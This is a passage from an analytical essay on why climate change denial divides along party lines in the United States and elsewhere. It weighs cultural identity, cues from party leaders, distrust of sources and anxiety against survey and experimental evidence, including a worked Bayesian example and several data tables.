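Kahan also takes his results as a sign that global warming arouses fear or dread in conservatives and liberals alike. When asked what scientists believe, most people on both sides attributed almost any harmful effect to warming, whether or not scientists do. If he is right, fear alone can't explain why one side is so much more likely to deny that humans are warming the planet. But a conservative who thinks scientists are alarmists would also guess that they expect warming to cause skin cancer, even if he felt no fear himself, so the answers are better evidence of scientists' reputation than of respondents' emotions.

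### Do the scales measure values?

The value scales can explain climate denial only if they measure something other than political opinions, and it isn't obvious that they do. A person who is asked whether the government "should put limits on the choices individuals can make" may be thinking of environmental regulations. If so, her answer correlates with her views on the climate because it is partly an answer about climate policy.

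Kahan and colleagues reply that the values are not just party loyalty. The average hierarchical individualist in their survey was a slightly conservative independent who leaned Republican. Yet hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians disagreed about climate risk more than politics alone would predict for conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats. *Public perceptions of climate tipping points* similarly says that cultural worldviews explain differences in how people see risks better than political ideology, education or income does. The scales are therefore useful for prediction. But 12 questions usually measure a person's outlook more accurately than one question about party and one about ideology, so the scales might predict better even if they measured the same thing.

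Kahan's 2015 paper makes this problem harder to avoid. In that survey, the correlation between political outlook and perceived climate risk (0.65, ignoring the sign) was about as strong as the correlation between party and ideology (0.64). Kahan infers that all these answers reflect a single underlying identity. But if belief in climate change is part of that identity, the identity can't also explain the belief. Experiments such as the gun control one are more informative because the researchers change the evidence and see how people of different politics respond.

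The scales also fit poorly with the theory they came from. Douglas and Wildavsky's approach has two dimensions, which *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature* describes as "grid" (how far society should regulate individual behavior) and "group" (how far people prefer collective to individual life). Hierarchists are high on both and individualists are low on both, so they are opposites. Kahan combines the two in the hierarchical individualist, his typical climate skeptic. If his hierarchy scale corresponds to grid and his communitarian scale to group, this person is high on grid and low on group. The original scheme classes such a person as a fatalist, which doesn't seem to fit someone who admires industry. This mismatch doesn't necessarily make Kahan's scales worse at predicting anything, but it means that evidence for them is not automatically evidence for the older theory.

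### Outside the United States

Several of the statements refer to American arguments, such as whether minorities want equal rights or "special rights". Researchers have also used the scales in Britain, the Netherlands and Switzerland, according to *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy*, a study of attitudes to immigration. That study averaged all 12 answers into a single score of how conservative a person's outlook was. The combined score was acceptably consistent, but it loses the distinction between hierarchy and individualism that was supposed to set cultural cognition apart from left and right.

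The widening gap also doesn't seem to appear in other countries. Kotz, Giese and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians*, analyzed surveys of 18,281 citizens and 714 politicians in Australia, Israel and six European countries. In every country, people on the right believed less in human-caused climate change than people on the left, but the difference was no larger among people with a university education (p = 0.529). A degree is a rough substitute for science literacy, so this doesn't directly contradict the American survey, but it suggests that education doesn't necessarily drive the two sides apart.

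The gap among ordinary citizens was also modest. Fairly left-wing citizens scored 5.46 out of 7 on belief in human-caused climate change, and fairly right-wing ones scored 4.89, so both groups leaned toward accepting it. In Kahan's American survey, 75% of people on the left and 22% of those on the right said that humans were the main cause of warming. The American gap looks much wider, although the questions differ too much for an exact comparison.

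If hierarchical and individualist values led directly to doubt, people who hold them should doubt climate change wherever action on it would mean regulating industry, which is nearly everywhere. If doubt depends on the issue having become a mark of group identity, it should be strongest where political parties have fought over it. *Sampling and processing of climate change information and disinformation*, a study of three countries, favors the second explanation. It suggests that people are motivated to protect their identity once an issue has become partisan, as climate change has in the United States and increasingly has in Germany. On that view, a person's values don't lead to doubt until someone has made climate change a party issue.

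## Party leaders, trusted sources and motivated reasoning

Both American parties once supported environmental protection. A Republican president, Richard Nixon, signed the Clean Air Act of 1970 and established the Environmental Protection Agency. Few politicians of the time had any position on the climate, however. Swanson (2026), in *From reflexivity to anti-reflexivity*, says that the parties seemed to agree in the 1970s that humans were warming the planet, but the speeches and laws she cites are about dirty air, land and water. Both parties were willing to regulate industry, and that agreement began to break down before most Americans had heard of global warming.

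### How climate became a party issue

Ronald Reagan's administration treated environmental regulation as a burden, and conservative politicians and think tanks continued the campaign against it after him. According to Swanson, the campaign struggled at first because the public still supported the environmental movement. The campaigners then stopped attacking regulations and the EPA directly and began to dispute the science behind the regulations. Some companies joined in for their own reasons. The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group whose members included oil, coal and car companies, spent the 1990s emphasizing doubts about climate science and opposing limits on emissions.

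Members of Congress divided over environmental protection before the public did. In *Climate-Change Views*, a 2008 article for Gallup, the sociologist Riley Dunlap reports that Democrats in Congress had voted for environmental protection somewhat more often than Republicans since 1970, and that the difference became much larger after Republicans won the House in 1994. From the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, Democratic voters were only about 10 percentage points more likely than Republican voters to want more spending on the environment. After governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh attacked both the proposed cuts in emissions and the evidence for warming. Republican leaders became more skeptical, and Dunlap thinks their voters followed.

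This order of events suggests that voters took their lead from politicians and broadcasters. But solution aversion could also explain the timing, because Kyoto gave Americans a specific remedy to dislike.

The table combines Dunlap's figures with those in Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, which reports a March 2026 poll.

| | Earliest figure | 2008 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
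| Effects of warming have already begun: Democrats | 46% (1997) | 76% | 82% |
| Effects of warming have already begun: Republicans | 47% (1997) | 41% | 28% |
| Warming is due more to human activity: Democrats | 72% (2001) | 73% | 90% |
| Warming is due more to human activity: Republicans | 52% (2001) | 42% | 28% |
| News exaggerates the seriousness: Democrats | 23% (1997) | 18% | 3% |
| News exaggerates the seriousness: Republicans | 34% (1997) | 59% | 71% |

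In 1997, Democrats and Republicans gave nearly the same answer about whether the effects of global warming had begun. By 2026 they were 54 points apart, as the share saying the effects had begun rose by 36 points among Democrats and fell by 19 among Republicans. On the cause of warming, Republicans moved a little more than Democrats. An explanation of the gap therefore has to cover people who became more convinced as well as people who became less so.

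Most of this doesn't show in the national totals. Between 2003 and 2008, the share of Americans who mainly blamed human activity barely changed, from 61% to 58%, while the gap between the parties nearly doubled, from 16 points to 31. Resources' *American Opinion on Global Warming*, which describes surveys about the public debate over Kyoto in late 1997, also warns that opinion can look stable while groups within the public shift. The party figures can mislead too, because Gallup doesn't follow the same people from year to year. If a Republican who accepts the science leaves the party, the party looks more skeptical even though nobody has changed their mind about the climate.

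Democrats and Republicans are 62 points apart on whether humans are causing global warming in Gallup's latest poll, and 54 points apart in Pew's from the same month. The polls may differ because Pew lets people say they are unsure or see no solid evidence of warming, and because it groups independents with the party they lean toward. The parties disagree less about whether the planet is warming at all. Muhlenberg College (2025) found that 94% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans saw solid evidence of rising temperatures.

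Guber's *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013), which compares Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010, found that concern about other environmental problems divided by party in a similar way to concern about climate change. Few of those problems threaten a global catastrophe, so dread is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

### Signals from party leaders

In 2015, James Inhofe, the Republican chair of the Senate's environment committee, carried a snowball onto the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming. This gave viewers a party cue, since even those who knew nothing about the climate could learn what a leading Republican thought about global warming. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes such cues as shortcuts that spare people the effort of working out a hard question, but often unreliable ones, because voters may follow them mechanically.

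John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign suggests that people don't simply adopt their own leaders' views. McCain, the Republican nominee, had proposed climate legislation in the Senate, and The Society Pages' *Are Warming Temperatures a Scientific Consensus or Hoax?* (2016) says his position on climate change was nearly identical to Barack Obama's. Dunlap wondered at the time whether Republican voters would move toward McCain's position, but if they did, it didn't last. By 2010, the share of Americans who attributed warming mainly to humans had fallen to 50%, the lowest Gallup has recorded, and Republicans are now 14 points less likely to do so than they were when McCain ran.

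Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that Democratic support for climate science made Republicans more skeptical, because people react against the other party's leaders. They measured skepticism with nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 and used software to track party messages in the news. According to Big Think, skepticism among Republicans rose after Democrats spoke out more for climate science, but changes in opinion did not predict later changes in the messages. This makes it less likely that politicians were just responding to the public. But a climate bill in Congress could prompt Democrats to give speeches and conservative broadcasters to attack the science at about the same time. In that case, the broadcasters might have changed people's minds, rather than the Democrats.

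Merkley and Stecula addressed this problem with an experiment. They recruited about 3,000 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them a statement about the scientific consensus along with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat. The results supported the idea that cues from leaders can make some people more skeptical. Mechanical Turk workers are not a representative sample, but the researchers controlled who saw which cue, so a climate bill or a hostile broadcast can't explain the results.

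Merkley and Stecula use these findings to play down the role of industry, writing in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* that there is little evidence that the misinformation campaign "directly reached or influenced the public in a meaningful way." They may be right about direct influence, but a campaign that convinced Republican politicians could still have reached voters through them, which is close to Dunlap's account. Republicans would also have had less reason to treat a Democratic speech on climate change as an attack if their own leaders had given similar speeches.

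A comparison with evolution also supports the view that party cues contribute to climate doubt. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who took in more news were more likely to doubt global warming but no more likely to doubt evolution. If conservatives distrusted all science that conflicted with their outlook, we would expect news consumption to be linked to both doubts or to neither. Tesler argues that political leaders sent conservatives signals about climate change, whereas doubts about evolution had other origins.

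Party cues may also explain why education widens the divide in the United States, since educated people may know their party's position better. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026), about one in five Republicans at every level of education mainly blamed human activity. But the share of Republicans who blamed natural patterns rose from 29% among those with no more than a high school diploma to 48% among those with a postgraduate degree. Among Democrats, the share who blamed human activity rose from 63% to 90% between the same two levels of education.

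Cues from a person's own side have limited influence, though. In February 2026, under a Republican president, the EPA overturned its finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, which had been the basis for federal limits on emissions. According to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions*, 76% of liberal and moderate Republican voters and 45% of conservative ones still supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant.

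A Republican messenger may do little to persuade Republicans to support climate action. *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather* (Bayes, Druckman and Molden, 2026) describes an experiment in which Republicans read one of eight messages calling for government action on climate change, from either a Republican or a Democratic former member of Congress. None of the messages increased support for government action, and three reduced it. The identity account predicts that a messenger from the group would do better. However, the experiment measured support for a policy rather than belief in the science, and one retired politician may have little influence compared with the rest of the party.

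### How two honest people can end up far apart

If the same message persuades people less when it comes from the other party, that is evidence against the dread account, but it doesn't show that loyalty is the cause. A Republican might give more weight to Republican speakers because he thinks they are better informed or less likely to mislead him.

Many researchers had explained the party divide over climate change by directional motivated reasoning, which means reasoning toward a conclusion one wants rather than an accurate one. Kahan's identity-protective reasoning is one kind. In a 2019 review, *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued that researchers had been too quick to rule out another explanation. They pointed out that most of the same results would appear if everybody wanted to be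 accurate but people disagreed about which evidence was credible.

A calculation shows how large a disagreement this can produce. Suppose Maria and Paul each think there is a 50% chance that humans are the main cause of warming, and then read a report in which a panel of scientists says they are. Maria thinks the scientists would be 90% likely to write this if it were true and 10% likely if it were false, so to her the report is nine times as likely if humans are the cause. Paul agrees about the 90%, but he has heard that scientists get grants by raising alarms, and thinks they would be 75% likely to write the same thing even if it were false. To him the report is only 1.2 times as likely if humans are the cause (0.90 / 0.75).

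To apply Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, a person multiplies their starting odds by this ratio. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1.

| | Odds before | How many times likelier the report is if humans are the cause | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 1 to 1 | 9 | 9 to 1 | 9 / 10 = 90% |
| Paul | 1 to 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.2 / 2.2 ≈ 55% |

They started with the same opinion and read the same report, and they are now 35 points apart. Neither wished for a particular answer or made a mistake in reasoning. Paul may be badly wrong about how scientists behave, but he could have picked up that error in good faith.

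More reports might not bring their views closer. If Paul treated each report as independent evidence, he would need about 12 to reach 90% confidence. But if he thinks the same pressure to win grants affects every panel, the second report adds little to the first and the twelfth adds almost nothing.

Distrust can even explain why people sometimes believe a claim less after hearing it. Suppose Paul thinks Democratic politicians talk most about climate change when the evidence is weak and they need to rally support. He considers a Democratic speech on the subject 0.8 times as likely if humans are the cause as if they are not. If he starts out 50% sure that humans are the cause, hearing the speech would lower his estimate to 44%. So the backlash that Merkley and Stecula found could come from distrust, without any wish to disagree.

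Many other findings allow both explanations. Bayes and colleagues describe an experiment in which Republicans rated an argument about oil drilling as weaker when they thought it came from Democrats, and Democrats rated it as weaker when they thought it came from Republicans. In another study, 72% of strong Republicans knew that scientists thought humans were causing climate change, but only 36% thought so themselves. Those who knew but disagreed may have been protecting their identity, or they may, like Paul, have considered scientists a poor guide. In a third study, conservative Republicans using an imitation search engine were less likely than liberal Democrats to choose articles about climate change. They could have been avoiding unwelcome facts, or they could have expected to learn nothing from the articles.

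Age differences within the Republican party fit the trust explanation fairly well. In the Pew survey, about 40% of Republicans under 30 mainly blamed human activity for warming, compared with 8% of those aged 65 and over, while Democrats' answers did not vary with age. Younger and older Republicans probably get their news from different places. The younger ones may instead care less about the party.

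The main weakness of the trust explanation is that people may choose whom to trust out of loyalty. Suppose a conservative broadcaster convinces Paul that scientists exaggerate. If Paul trusts the broadcaster because that is what conservatives do, group identity still explains his doubt, although less directly, but it doesn't if he trusts the broadcaster for having been right about things Paul could check. Surveys rarely include enough questions to tell these cases apart.

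People read tables about gun control and similar subjects more accurately when the answer suited their politics, even allowing for what they already believed. Trust can't easily explain this either, because they all got the tables from the same researchers. Directional reasoning therefore probably does happen, but these results don't show whether it causes much of the climate divide.

### Changing the motive

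Researchers can test whether motives matter by changing what people want while keeping the evidence and its source the same. Bayes, Druckman, Molden and Avery Goods tried this with Republicans in an experiment published in 2020. They prompted some participants to aim for accuracy and others to think about their party or their values, then gave them messages about climate change. In their 2026 chapter, Bayes and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that the wish to be accurate and the wish to stay connected to a group both affect opinions about climate change, and that messages on the subject seldom backfire. However, the motive aroused by a prompt may not be the one people have when they watch the news at home.

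In *What Motivates Reasoning?*, Groenendyk and Krupnikov (2021) found that adding a single word, the label "political", to information made people want to argue against it and moved their opinions further apart. Without the label, they found no sign of this motive. They conclude that people treat politics as a contest and reason accordingly, but do not approach all information that way. The label might also have made readers suspect they were being manipulated, which would be a reason for distrust. Even so, the result suggests that people who argue against climate science in a political debate might read the same facts more calmly elsewhere.

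The largest of these experiments tested a more selfish motive. A man who flies abroad several times a year might feel less guilty if he doubted that flying did any harm. *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024) tried to create a small version of this motive. It was a registered report, which means that the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected any data, so they could not drop the study if the results were disappointing.

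The sample of 4,000 American adults matched the population in age, sex, income, region and education. In one group of about 800, each person learned of a $20 donation to an organization that fights climate change and could take the money instead. A comparison group of the same size could only divide $20 between two such organizations. The researchers paid out for one in ten participants, chosen at random. Afterward, both groups guessed how many climate scientists out of 100 doubted that human activity was the main cause of recent warming, and could earn up to $4 for accuracy. Stoetzer and Zimmermann expected people who could take the money to guess higher, since it is easier to take $20 from a climate charity if the science seems uncertain.

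About 41% of those who had the chance took the money, but the group as a whole did not become more skeptical. On average, its members thought that 33.3 scientists in 100 doubted human causation, compared with 35.6 in the group that could not take the money. That difference is opposite to the prediction and could easily be chance (p = 0.155). The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 fewer doubting scientists to 0.8 more. If those who gave the money away were unaffected, this interval rules out an average increase of more than about two scientists among those who took it. By comparison, Republicans in the group that could not take the money guessed 13 more doubters than Democrats did.

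Two further tests produced similar results. In one, people chose between a video that followed the science and a slanted one that disputed it. Of those who could take the $20, 49.7% chose the slanted video, compared with 51.5% of those who could not. In the other, some people learned about the videos before deciding what to do with the money, so they could plan to excuse keeping it by watching the slanted one. Of these, 44% kept the money, compared with 41% of those who learned about the videos afterward, a difference that could also be chance (p = 0.25).

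The questions were sensitive enough to detect doubt, since 60% of Republicans but only 39% of Democrats chose the slanted video in the group that could not take the money. A more serious possibility is that people who gave up the $20 became more convinced, to justify their sacrifice, and that this canceled out an increase in doubt among those who kept it. Stoetzer and Zimmermann found some signs of this in an unplanned analysis.

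Norgaard explains denial in Norway partly by guilt about flying and oil, which helped keep people silent. If guilt also led people to reject the science, those who took money from a climate charity should have been at least slightly more likely to reject it, and they were not. But $20 is a small thing to feel guilty about, and Stoetzer and Zimmermann suggest that many people may think harming the climate is acceptable and so need no excuse.

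Stoetzer and Zimmermann stress that their experiment tested self-interest and not party identity, so it provides little evidence for or against the identity account. They suggest that group identity may be the stronger motive. In the University of Bonn's *Why Are People Climate Change Deniers?* (2024), Zimmermann says that the data contain some indications of this, but they are weak. Democrats and Republicans responded to the temptation in opposite directions, but neither response was statistically significant. The large party difference in the guesses fits the identity account, but we would also expect it if Republicans had trusted different sources from Democrats.

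### Whether extreme weather changes minds

Extreme weather might make people care more about accuracy than about their side, because the weather itself isn't partisan and someone whose house has flooded has a practical reason to find out whether it will flood again. Bayes and colleagues reviewed the research on this question and also considered whether danger makes skeptics cling to their position.

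They found little support for either idea. Hot weather leads people to search for information about climate change, but a study of 46 countries found the effect was small and lasted only a few days. Twitter discussion of climate change rose by 80% in the regions hit by 18 major hurricanes, then quickly died down. After a hurricane in North Carolina, Republicans directly affected by the storm moved closer to Democrats on average, but the most politically engaged and partisan Republicans became more skeptical.

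People who say that extreme weather has harmed them tend to support climate policy more, even if they are conservative. There is no such link for objective measures, such as how close they were to the disaster or how much damage it did to them. Feeling harmed may change people's minds, or people who already worry about the climate may be quicker to say that a storm harmed them.

These results don't show that Republicans refuse to learn from experience. Even a person with no political motive should change her mind only a little after a single flood, because floods also happen without human-caused warming, and any one flood is only slightly more likely with it. In a survey in Pittsburgh, Democrats and other residents noticed similar changes in flood risk, but Democrats more often attributed them to climate change. People who already believe humans are changing the climate will naturally see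 its effects in a flood, just as a doctor who knows measles is going around will suspect it in a child with a rash.

One of the studies raises a problem for Kahan's argument that being wrong about the climate does an individual no harm. When a hurricane approached Florida in 2017, residents of Republican-leaning areas were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to follow evacuation advice than residents of Democratic-leaning ones. Earlier hurricanes had shown no such gap. Kahan's refinery worker loses nothing by rejecting climate science, but a person who ignores a hurricane warning may drown. Some people evidently act on their distrust even when they are the ones in danger, which suggests that they are not just saying what their friends want to hear.

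Bayes and colleagues emphasize directional motives more than Druckman and McGrath did in 2019, although Druckman co-wrote both works. But they too call for more direct tests of people's motives and studies that follow the same people over time. Such studies could show whether a skeptic who loses his house to a flood changes his mind before or after he changes his news sources.

### What the motive implies about the belief

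Whether a doubter is loyal or distrustful affects how much his doubt should count as evidence. If a man would reject a claim 90% of the time whether it was true or false, his rejection tells us nothing about whether it is true, and we should ignore it. The opinion of a man who wants to be accurate is better evidence, but it is only as reliable as his sources. If they are bad, he can be sincere and careful and still be wrong.

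The two men also need different remedies. A source that the distrustful man finds credible could change his mind. Skeptics who read ordinary news articles about climate change became more concerned, so at least some of them are open to evidence. The loyal man probably won't care what researchers say. Stoetzer and Zimmermann think that changing his mind would require changing or weakening his group's identity, which nobody yet knows how to do.

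Loyalty can also explain why people accept the science. Bayes and colleagues expect liberals who want to agree with their side to endorse climate science regardless of what they might learn about it. Democrats' views on whether the effects of warming have begun have changed more since 1997 than Republicans' have, and probably not all Democrats read the research. The liberal Democrats in Kahan's survey who wrongly linked warming to skin cancer may have relied on a general sense that their side considers warming harmful.

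None of this is a reason to doubt that humans are warming the planet. The case depends on measurements and physics, and it would be just as strong if every Democrat had accepted it out of loyalty. A Democrat who has never read a climate study may still have a fairly reliable basis for her belief, if her party's leaders follow the scientists and would change their position if the scientists did. A Republican who relies on his own leaders is forming his belief in the same way, but his leaders have been a worse guide to what scientists have found.

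## Politics and anxiety compared as predictors of denial

Few studies have measured both politics and anxiety in the same people, which is necessary to show that politics matters more. *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change* (Hornsey, Harris and colleagues, 2016), the first meta-analysis of who believes in climate change, is good evidence that politics matters. It has no data on anxiety, so it can't show which matters more.

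### What 196 polls and studies found

Hornsey and colleagues combined 25 opinion polls and 171 academic studies from 56 countries, and calculated how strongly belief in climate change correlates with 27 variables. The table gives some of the average correlations. A positive number means that people who score higher on that variable are more likely to believe in climate change.

| | Correlation with belief | Share of variance |
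|---|---|---|
| Seeing nature as fragile and under threat from humans | 0.49 | 24% |
| Trust in scientists | 0.37 | 13% |
| Intending to vote for a left-wing party | 0.30 | 9% |
| Free-market ideology | −0.30 | 9% |
| Left-wing ideology | 0.15 | 2% |
| Education | 0.12 | 1% |
| Experience of extreme weather | 0.05 | 0.3% |

Party explains 9% of the variance in belief, and some of the other 91% is measurement error. But 9% is a larger effect than it sounds. If half of a population votes left and half votes right, and half believes in climate change, a correlation of 0.30 would mean that 65% of left-wing voters believe in it, compared with 35% of right-wing voters. With a correlation of 0.05, the split would be 52.5% to 47.5%.

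The party figure is twice the ideology figure, and Hornsey and colleagues infer that belief has more to do with supporting a particular party than with being liberal or conservative. However, the two figures cover different sets of countries. The party figure comes from 12 American and eight Australian polls, while at least 18 of the 30 data sets behind the ideology figure come from an international survey. If politics divides people over the climate more in the United States and Australia than elsewhere, party would look more important than ideology even if the two mattered equally within each country.

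The strongest correlation in the table, between environmental attitudes and belief in climate change, is the hardest to interpret. Abrahamse, Milfont and MacDonald, in *Predictors of New Zealanders’ belief in anthropogenic climate change*, also found that environmental attitudes were by far the best predictor of belief in a survey of 8,199 people. They used the same scale as many of the studies in the meta-analysis. One statement on that scale is "Humans are seriously abusing the environment", and anyone who agrees with it has already accepted something close to human-caused climate change. The correlation may therefore explain little about why people believe.

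None of the 27 variables was an emotion. Hornsey and colleagues also left out how risky people think climate change is and whether they think they can do anything about it, because those questions assume that the person already believes in it. That was a sensible way to avoid circular results, but it excluded the variables that could have supported the dread account, in which a sense of danger combined with helplessness causes denial.

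Hornsey and colleagues also did not test whether one correlation was larger than another. The gap between the correlations for trust in scientists and extreme weather is too wide to be chance, but the gap between those for trust in scientists and free-market ideology could be due to chance, given how much the results varied from study to study.

### Surveys that measured both

The psychologist Marlis Wullenkord has done some of the most direct work on the question. Wullenkord and Reese (2021), in *Avoidance, rationalization, and denial*, developed a questionnaire about how people protect themselves from the thought of climate change. They gave a pool of statements to 354 Germans, found that the answers fell into five groups, and confirmed this with another 453. Two are forms of interpretive denial: denying that the consequences will be severe for the world, and denying that they will be severe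 for oneself. The other three are forms of implicatory denial: avoiding the subject, denying any guilt, and making excuses for one's own part in the problem.

Wullenkord (2022), in *From denial of facts to rationalization and avoidance*, added questions about literal denial and surveyed 1,007 Germans. She also measured their ideology and how well their lives met three psychological needs: making their own choices, feeling capable and feeling close to others. According to self-determination theory, a theory of human motivation, people whose needs go unmet lack the resources to face a threat and become defensive instead. Unmet needs are not the same as anxiety, but a person who feels incapable and unable to choose resembles the powerless person in the dread account.

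Wullenkord's dissertation, *Psychological Self-Protection in the Face of Climate Change* (2021), includes an earlier version of the study that gives the correlations. One of her measures of ideology is right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for conservative norms, obedience and harsh punishment.

| Kind of denial | Correlation with right-wing authoritarianism | Correlation with having one's needs met |
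|---|---|---|
| Literal: denying the facts | 0.38 | −0.06 |
| Interpretive: denying severe consequences for the world | 0.38 | −0.06 |
| Interpretive: denying severe consequences for oneself | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| Implicatory: making excuses for one's own part | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| Implicatory: denying guilt | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Implicatory: avoiding the subject | 0.27 | −0.19 |

Ideology has the stronger correlation in every row, but by widely varying margins. Authoritarianism accounts for 14% of the variance in literal denial, about 40 times as much as needs do, and 7% of the variance in avoidance, only about twice as much as needs do. Avoidance is the kind of denial Norgaard observed in Norway, so her emotional explanation is strongest for the behavior she set out to explain.

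Denial of guilt doesn't fit the theory, because people whose needs were met denied guilt slightly more. Perhaps contented people feel less guilty. When Wullenkord put ideology, needs, values and gender into one model, ideology predicted all six kinds of denial, while unmet needs predicted only avoidance and excuses.

The two accounts could both be partly right if fear leads liberals to avoid the subject and conservatives to decide that warming is a hoax. If that were common, avoidance and literal denial should mostly occur in different people. In her data they tended to occur in the same people (r = 0.37), and a statistical search for distinct types of denier found groups that differed only in how much they denied overall. Some people agree with any statement on a questionnaire, which would raise this correlation, but the result still makes this combination of the two accounts less likely.

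In the same survey, Wullenkord, Tröger and colleagues (2021, *Anxiety and climate change*) measured climate anxiety with a German version of the Climate Anxiety Scale, which asks how far climate change disturbs a person's feelings and daily life. Anxious people were more likely to avoid the subject, as the dread account predicts. But according to Wullenkord's dissertation, they were generally less likely to show the other kinds of denial. On this evidence, fear is associated with avoiding the subject of climate change but not with disbelieving in it.

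How much this shows depends on what the scale measures. Wullenkord, Tröger and colleagues themselves concluded that it captures general climate-related emotional impairment better than it captures anxiety. Hempel, Geiger and Betsch (2025) were more positive in *Toward a unified understanding of climate anxiety*. They tested it and a rival scale on 1,003 people and found that the two seem to measure the same thing, which is distinct both from thinking climate change is risky and from being a nervous person.

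Most people score very low on measures of climate anxiety. In a survey of 3,091 German adults, *Climate anxiety in Germany* found an average of 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. A scale designed to detect serious distress may not distinguish slightly uneasy people from calm ones. Ideology scales spread people out more evenly, which gives them an advantage in predicting almost anything.

In *Correlates of climate change skepticism*, Leka and Furnham (2024) compared politics with a broader measure of emotion. They asked 502 European adults to rate 22 statements about climate change, many of them typical of deniers. They also asked one question about politics and five about negative affectivity, a tendency to be anxious, moody and hostile. They then estimated how much each predicted doubt, controlling for the other and for age, education, religion and several other traits.

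People who were one standard deviation more liberal had, on average, 0.35 standard deviations less doubt about the honesty of climate scientists and the human cause of warming. A difference of one standard deviation in negative affectivity was associated with a difference of only 0.06, which could easily be chance (p = 0.353). For statements that played down the problem, such as that climate change has as many benefits as drawbacks, the figures were 0.37 for politics and 0.01 for negative affectivity. Politics was the better predictor even though it was measured with one question and negative affectivity with five, so cruder measurement of emotion doesn't explain the difference.

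The exception was a small group of stranger claims, such as the idea that the Chinese invented global warming to damage Western manufacturing. People high in negative affectivity were more likely to agree with these (r = 0.19). This fits Haltinner and Sarathchandra's hypothesis that frightened people turn to conspiracy theories. But once Leka and Furnham controlled for politics and the other traits, the link shrank to 0.10 and was no longer significant. The group also included the claim that warming is God's punishment, which a person can hardly believe while denying that the planet is warming.

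### Skeptics who worry

Haltinner and colleagues measured fear among skeptics by surveying 1,000 people in Idaho, Oregon and Washington who doubted either that the climate is changing or that humans are the cause. Each person rated how much worry and dread they felt when thinking about climate change, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (an extreme amount).

About a quarter of the skeptics called climate change a hoax. They scored 0.77 points lower on worry and 0.50 points lower on dread than other skeptics of the same gender, politics and religious views. Politics made a larger difference across the full seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. Each step toward very conservative lowered worry by 0.26 points and dread by 0.27, so a very conservative skeptic would score about 1.6 points lower on each than a very liberal one.

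Some skeptics were still frightened. About 16% reported at least "quite a bit" of worry and 12% reported that much dread. A man in Oregon wrote, "I fear the human race is doomed." The frightened skeptics were seldom the firmest deniers. People who said the climate was not changing at all averaged 2.05 for worry, compared with 3.10 for the rest. The more worry or dread skeptics felt, the more they supported environmental policies, so fear did not seem to make them resist environmental action.

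These correlations don't show whether calm leads to disbelief or the reverse, and politics may affect both. *Pro-Environmental Behavior and Climate Change Anxiety, Perception, Hope, and Despair* (Leite, Lopes and Pereira, 2023) found that people on the left in Portugal were both more anxious about climate change and more convinced that it was real than people in the center or on the right. A simple correlation between anxiety and denial will therefore partly reflect politics.

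Experiments avoid this problem, but hardly any have compared the effects of politics and anxiety. Gerber and Anaki's experiment is one of the few that allow a rough comparison. In it, the gap between the parties was more than twice as large as the immediate effect of thinking about death.

### Whether denial hides the fear behind it

The main objection to all these surveys is that denial may hide the anxiety that caused it. Similarly, a researcher who surveyed people an hour after they took painkillers for headaches might find them in no more pain than anyone else, and wrongly conclude that people don't take painkillers for pain.

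A survey could mislead badly. Suppose 200 people hear about climate change for the first time. Half find it frightening, and fear makes them three times as likely to become deniers.

| | Became deniers | Went on believing |
|---|---|---|
| Frightened at first | 30 | 70 |
| Calm at first | 10 | 90 |

If nobody had been frightened, there would have been 20 deniers instead of 40, so fear caused half of the denial. Suppose that becoming a denier removes the fear. A survey taken afterward would find that none of the 40 deniers was frightened, while 70 of the 160 believers (44%) were, which would make it look as though fear prevented denial.

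Haltinner and colleagues take this possibility seriously, since believing in a conspiracy may itself be comforting. One man they interviewed, who thinks the United Nations is behind a climate hoax, told them, "I'm not a real emotional person. At all." Another interview wouldn't settle whether he was hiding his fear, had talked himself out of it, or had never felt any.

If the objection is right, the surveys can't count against the dread account, but they can't support it either. If frightened deniers would confirm the account and calm deniers would show that denial works, any finding about deniers' feelings would fit it, so its defenders need another kind of evidence.

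Researchers could look at general anxiety, which denial is unlikely to relieve. Someone who decides that warming is a hoax might stop worrying about floods, but would probably still worry about their job or health. If fear of climate change leads to denial, and generally anxious people are more prone to that fear, then generally anxious people should be somewhat more common among deniers. Wullenkord, Tröger and colleagues did find that generally anxious people were more anxious about the climate. Yet in Leka and Furnham's survey, negative affectivity, the tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions, had almost no correlation with doubt about climate science (r = 0.01).

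Even if the dread account is right, the expected correlation between general anxiety and denial is small. In the example above, initial fear correlates with later denial at 0.25. If general anxiety correlated with initial fear at 0.3, and affected denial only through that fear, it would correlate with denial at only 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. A survey of 502 people has a margin of error of about ±0.09, so it couldn't reliably distinguish 0.075 from zero. It could rule out a much stronger effect. If initial fear correlated with denial at 0.6, general anxiety should correlate with denial at about 0.18, well above what Leka and Furnham found. So the evidence counts against fear as the dominant cause of doubt about climate science, but fear could still be one cause among several.

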